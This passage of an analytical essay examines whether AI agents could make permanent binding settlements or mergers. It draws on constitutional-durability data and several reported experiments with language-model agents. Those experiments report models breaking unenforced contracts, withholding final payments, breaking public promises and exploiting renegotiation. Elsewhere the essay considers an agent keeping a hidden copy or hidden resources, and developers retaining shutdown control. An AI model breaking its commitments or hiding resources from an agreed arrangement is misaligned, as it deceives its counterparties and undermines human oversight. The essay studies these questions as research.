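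African leaders again demanded at least two permanent seats on the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained that "five nations possess a permanent power that the other 188 do not". The United States said in 2024, under President Biden, that it would support two permanent African seats. allAfrica's *SA Pushes for Permanent African Representation On UN Security Council* (2026) reports that negotiations over reform were still going on when South Africa raised the issue in September 2026.

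Changing the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each can therefore block any change that would reduce its influence, even though the balance of power that gave it the seat ended long ago. An amendment clause for merger weights would have the same defect if every original agent, or a copy of it, had to approve a new member.

The council's terms have survived without a war like Lebanon's, perhaps partly because they matter less. A veto gives a country power over the council's decisions but no direct claim on the resources of others. Countries can also ignore the council or act without its approval. Merger weights would determine how everything the agents own is used, so anyone excluded would lose much more.

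### How long constitutions last

Two cases are weak evidence of how long political settlements usually survive. For *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected data on the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They count a constitution as dead when a state formally suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's own amendment rules.

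Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that about 7% of constitutions last less than two years, half end by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, similarly reports that half last longer than 19 years.

Constitutions that are easy to amend last much longer. Elkins and colleagues measured ease of amendment by estimating how each amendment procedure affects the chance of an amendment in a given year, controlling for other causes of political change. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. They attribute the difference to the choices of ambitious leaders. A president who wants a third term, for example, may amend a flexible constitution but throw out a rigid one.

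The size of this effect is uncertain. Ginsburg and Melton later found that formal amendment rules are poor predictors of how often countries amend their constitutions, which casts doubt on the measure. There are also clear exceptions, such as the US Constitution, which has lasted since 1789 despite being hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking for most of her life.

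Norway's constitution, the second oldest still in force, fits the theory better. It has survived while the distribution of power under it changed almost completely. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports 316 amendments in 67 years since 1814. At first, only property owners and civil servants could vote. Amendments extended the vote to taxpayers in 1884, to most men over 25 in 1898, to women who paid taxes in 1907, and to everyone over 25 in 1913.

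Long-lived constitutions are therefore poor evidence for fixed weights. Norway's constitution resembles a settlement whose terms adjust, and most constitutions that did not adjust soon ended. A merger with permanent weights probably would not break down in the same way, but that durability makes bad weights more dangerous.

### When nobody can object

Unfair political settlements usually come under pressure because the people they exclude keep some power. They can protest, strike, refuse to pay taxes or take up arms. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution depends on citizens or elites willing to act together to defend it. When drafters leave out an important group, its members have less reason to defend the constitution. Elkins and colleagues mention Iraq's 2005 constitution, whose legitimacy suffered because Sunni leaders stayed out of the drafting.

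A complete merger removes this pressure. The original agents have given up their resources, and anyone who was left out faces a successor that controls nearly everything and doesn't depend on taxpayers or soldiers who could stop cooperating. Lebanon's Muslims obtained equal representation after a terrible war, but people with no weight in a merged AI might not even be able to start one, so the absence of conflict would not be evidence that the terms were fair.

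Flexibility helps settlements in human politics last, but the settlement in a complete merger would last without it, so the signatories' reason for including flexibility would have to be to get the terms right. A review date would not be enough, because a review helps only those who have someone to negotiate for them.

The agents could instead write a share for outsiders into the combined function, so that the successor would serve those outsiders without outside pressure. The agents might give up little by doing this. Suppose Forethought's two countries set aside 20% of the 10,000 units for people and agents who have no part in the deal. Each country would then get 4,000 units instead of 5,000. With logarithmic utility, it would keep about 94% of its gain from giving up the gamble.

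Agents with linear utilities would lose a fifth of their shares. Even if the loss is small, the outsiders have nothing to offer in return, so the signatories would accept it only if they cared about the outsiders or feared that an outsider might become strong enough to cause trouble before the merger was complete.

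## Whether AI agents can make a settlement binding

Any term of a settlement, such as a share reserved for outsiders, is worthless if the agents can break it later. Separate agents need something that holds them to their agreement for as long as it lasts. Merging agents have to hand over their resources correctly once, after which none of them has the means to break the terms.

### What a permanent merger requires

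A merger is permanently binding only if it meets four conditions:

1. Each agent has an objective that the others can identify.
2. The agents can show that their successor maximizes the agreed combination of those objectives.
3. Each agent transfers all its resources and keeps no hidden copy of itself.
4. No outsider can undo the merger afterwards.

Merger weights multiply utility functions, but an AI may not have a utility function that anyone can write down. Critics of Dai's proposal pointed out that even an AI that acts as if it maximizes one may encode its goals somewhere inside a neural network. Dai replied that the agents could find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and have the successor maximize a weighted average of those parts' outputs, but conceded that they would probably still need to look inside the networks to set the weights. This seems right, because utility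 has no natural unit.

An AI's goals might also be impossible to separate from the rest of its network. Dai expected AIs with separable goals and nearly the same intelligence to outcompete such an AI, because they could merge and coordinate better. More generally, Dai argued that AI designers can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and that competition would favor the kinds that coordinate well. This is a reason to expect that AIs will eventually be able to merge, but it does not help two existing AIs whose goals cannot be separated. The argument also assumes that merging has a large advantage over skillful bargaining, which is disputed.

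Checking the successor may be easier than checking an existing AI, as Dai argued, because both sides can watch it being built. If the successor is a neural network, though, watching its training may not reveal what goal it ends up with. Separate agents could also use this method, with an AI rebuilding itself from scratch under its rival's supervision and writing a promise not to attack into its new code. If agents can verify a successor, they can probably also verify treaty-keeping versions of each other, which removes much of a merger's advantage in enforcement.

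An agent might also agree to merge and then keep its resources. To discourage this, the agents could give the successor a fallback plan. If only one side transfers its resources, the successor uses them to defend that side. The plan works only if the successor can tell what the other side has kept, and an AI that can copy itself onto computers anywhere in the world is much harder to track than a person.

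Outsiders could interfere with any merger made while humans still control AI. The long-lived institutions in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* have the backing of most of the world's major powers, which a merger between AIs might lack. Dai noted that an AI whose developers can shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with an AI that allows no such control, because the second AI would be giving up its resources to a successor that the first AI's developers could later alter. Developers who keep this control therefore limit which permanent settlements their AIs can make.

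### A die roll in place of a war

Dai used an example to show that agreeing on who would win a war is not enough to prevent it. Countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on any number from one to nine. Each country would have the same odds as in the war and save $1 trillion.

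But if A loses the roll, it still has its army. If it then attacks, its total chance of taking over B is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

so B's chance of staying independent falls from 10% to 1%.

Whether the loser fights depends on the stakes. Suppose control of B is worth V trillion dollars to each side. After losing the roll, A gains by fighting if 0.9V is more than 1, or V is above about 1.1. B gains by fighting after a loss only if 0.1V is more than 1, or V is above 10. If control is worth $5 trillion, A would fight after losing the roll, but B would accept a loss. If it is worth $20 trillion, either side would fight after losing, so the roll would not be binding.

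B could instead surrender in exchange for a payment that makes up for losing its 10% chance of winning. But once A has taken over B, A can take the payment back.

The same problem would affect AIs that merge by lottery, where a random draw decides whose goal the successor pursues. They can avoid it by transferring their resources, including their armies, to the successor before the draw, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with.

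### Enforcers that both sides build

Separate agents could give an enforcer just enough power to uphold their agreement and keep the rest themselves. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly create an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to the terms of a deal and strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. The enforcer would not need to be stronger than both countries combined. If each country kept 40% of all military power and the enforcer had 20%, a country that broke the deal would face the 60% held by the enforcer and the other country.

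States have never managed to build such a force, because control of it would become the most valuable prize in world politics. Forethought thinks AI could change this, because the two sides would design the enforcer's motives together and could in principle make them easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. A merger requires nearly the same of its successor, but the enforcer's task is simpler because it only has to know each side's share. In the Consensus-1 scenario, for example, the agents never have to combine their utility functions.

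Each country could also bind itself by giving an AI the power to retaliate against a broken deal even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, as the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to do after a nuclear attack. Forethought expects an AI version to be much less crude, answering a small violation with a small response. Or a country could install a system that would damage the country itself if it broke the deal. But its rival would have to check that the system worked this way, which may be as hard as checking for violations directly.

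Forethought also describes a partial merger, in which two powers centralize functions that they would otherwise duplicate, and so come to depend on each other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. In a related proposal, Goldstein and Salib suggest that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Members can still leave a partial merger, as the United Kingdom did when it left the EU in 2020, but leaving is difficult.

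Forethought is fairly unsure whether any combination of these devices could sustain a deal between great powers, but is more hopeful than not. One worry is that human leaders might find the most promising devices too strange and untested to rely on.

Enforcement is much easier for narrow agreements. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that holds an AI agent to a contract without examining its goals. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each use of one of the contract's tools, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the terms. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, and the untrusted agent has to do the finding.

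In one example, a travel agency's AI arranges a three-night trip for a family with a budget of €2,000. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and this one isn't, so the Airlock rejects the booking. The agency gets its €300 fee once its AI proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained a visa, and the family cannot withhold the money.

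Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious. The proof covers one agent under one contract. It assumes that the Airlock works as described, that its models of the tools are accurate, and that the agent can reach what the contract protects only through the Airlock. Two rival AIs could use an Airlock to trade computing time, but an AI with its own factories and weapons could attack without going through it.

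### Hold-up between AI agents

An agreement can also fail because one side reopens it after the other has taken a step that can't be undone. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier can adapt a machine for one customer. The adaptation costs $8,000 and raises the machine's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but is of no use to anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000 for the work. The supplier will accept, because otherwise it gets nothing for the work, and will end up $7,000 worse off. A supplier that expects this will not adapt the machine, so the two lose a joint gain of $4,000.

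A contract can prevent this by giving the customer an option to buy the machine at $15,000. The customer will use the option only if the supplier has adapted the machine, since an unadapted one is worth $10,000 to the customer. The supplier therefore adapts the machine and earns $7,000. But if the customer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will again offer almost nothing, so the option no longer protects the supplier.

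People do not behave quite as this theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, sellers invested much more often when they had an option contract that could be renegotiated than when they had no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that people use the contract price to judge what each side deserves.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game with the same structure, played by two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each told to maximize its own side's profit. The models played 96 business scenarios under each of five sets of rules, in three pairings: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to Sol. This gave 288 games per set of rules. The table shows how often the seller invested by adapting the product.

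| Rules | Theory predicts investment | Humans | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract; the buyer names a price | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| As above, with $15,000 mentioned as a non-binding reference price | No | not tested | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, with no renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, with renegotiation allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |

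The AI agents followed the theory in every game. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign because it expected to pay $15,000 for an unadapted product worth $10,000. Yao and colleagues also asked buyers separately what they would offer for a product the seller had already adapted. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even when the amounts were tripled and the product was worth $66,000.

To test whether the instruction to maximize profit had produced these results by itself, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction, using the rules for no contract and for the two kinds of option. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue before deciding whether to invest, since the question might have prompted them to calculate it. With or without the instruction, every seller still invested under the option without renegotiation, and none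 did under the other rules. One of the two wordings of the game still described payoffs as profit, but the results were the same under both.

The models might also have recalled the textbook answer that options protect investment. Yao and colleagues therefore set the option price in some games below the value of the unadapted product. The buyer would then use the option whether or not the seller adapted the product, so adapting would only add to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted the product, so they were not investing whenever they saw an option.

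These results are good evidence that capable AI agents will exploit a right to renegotiate where many people would not. Separate agents that plan to review their terms should therefore expect to miss out on some investments that would benefit both of them. The results do not count against rules that adjust the terms automatically, because neither side can make a new demand under such rules.

However, all the games were one-shot commercial deals. Agents that expect to trade again could punish a buyer that exploited them, if they cared enough about the future. The study also used only two main models, and the human results came from a different laboratory with different procedures.

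The experimenters also enforced the ban on renegotiation themselves, which could be difficult outside a laboratory. If the buyer let the option lapse after the seller had adapted the product, someone would have to stop them from agreeing on a new price, because both would gain from it.

A completed merger would end this kind of hold-up because the successor would adapt the product itself, spending $8,000 to add $12,000 of value. But the agents could face the same problem during the transfer. An agent that hands over its factories first is like a seller that has already adapted the product, and a rival that has handed over nothing yet could demand a larger merger weight.

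### Contracts that agents write themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let AI agents negotiate their own contracts, whereas the experimenters wrote them in Yao and colleagues' games. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for every square it entered. Red started with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, so they often needed each other's help. A player that reached the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it had left.

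Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced those promises. Players failed to pay 32% of the time on average across six models, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues compared this with three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate before their first move:

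- **Code for trades.** The players agreed on squares that they would pay for, and a program transferred the chips automatically. A player that could not pay scored zero for the whole game.
- **Ordinary language for trades.** The players reached the same kind of agreement in conversation, and another AI model judged which moves it covered.
- **Code for points.** The players agreed to transfer up to 20 points to each other on reaching the goal.

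Trading contracts written in code raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as those in code, but neither kind usually covered enough to finish the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts more often seemed to think they had already arranged everything, and turned down trades they still needed.

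The form of the contract also affected who gained. On boards where Red could finish alone and Blue could not, trading contracts in code raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Agreements about squares tended to be balanced, even though Red had the stronger position. Agreements about points were often very unequal, and a stronger player that made take-it-or-leave-it demands gained a net 7.4 points on average. A merger weight is more like a share of points than a list of squares, so AIs bargaining over weights may use their full bargaining power.

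That last inference is speculative. The models were older and weaker than those Yao and colleagues used, and most played each board only once with each kind of contract. The players could not renegotiate, and the experimenters' software carried out the terms.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

When nobody enforces an agreement, current AI agents often break it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on supply contracts, such as one to deliver meals over several weeks. They told each model to maximize its own payoff, and its partner kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the final payment once all the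 goods had arrived, much as the traders in Salib and Goldstein's model would attack if they knew which trade was the last.

Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. Easier contracts did not make them more reliable. In a separate negotiation test, about 15% of the contracts the models agreed on left at least one side worse off than no deal, and binding enforcement would have held that side to its mistake.

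Simple promises are no more dependable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios, although the experimenters had assigned the promises, which may have made the models less likely to keep them. In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models made their own announcements over ten rounds and acted against them between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the game. Some of these deviations were harmless, as when Llama-4-Maverick announced a selfish choice and then cooperated.

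Repeated play sometimes led agents to keep their announcements more often. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. In groups that mixed models, however, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

Given these results, separate agents seem to need outside enforcement or a lasting relationship to make a settlement binding. Reputation could partly substitute for these, but only if agents cannot escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Changing identity may be easy for AIs that can copy themselves.

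### The nearest experiment to a merger

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting six AI models to cooperate. One was a mediator, a program that makes decisions for any agent that delegates to it. Each agent proposed a mediator, and the agents then voted on which to use.

A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and a player that refuses to delegate cannot get more than 1. The fallback plan for a successor that receives resources from only one side works similarly.

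The table gives the average results across four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
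| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Enforced payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediators and enforced payments worked best at first, which supports binding arrangements. But after selection, repeated play did almost as well without enforcement, which is encouraging for separate agents. These games did not let one player destroy another, so they did not test the kind of attack that repeated play cannot deter.

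The mediator is closer to a merger than anything in the other experiments, where the agents make all their own choices. Like a successor, it takes over decisions from agents that chose its design together. But it does so for only one game, and the agents keep their own goals and payoffs. They learn each other's payoffs from the instructions, and they can trust the mediator because the experimenters run it exactly as designed. To test a merger, researchers would need agents that are not told each other's goals. The agents would have to build a successor, check it themselves, and give it resources that they could have hidden or used to fight.
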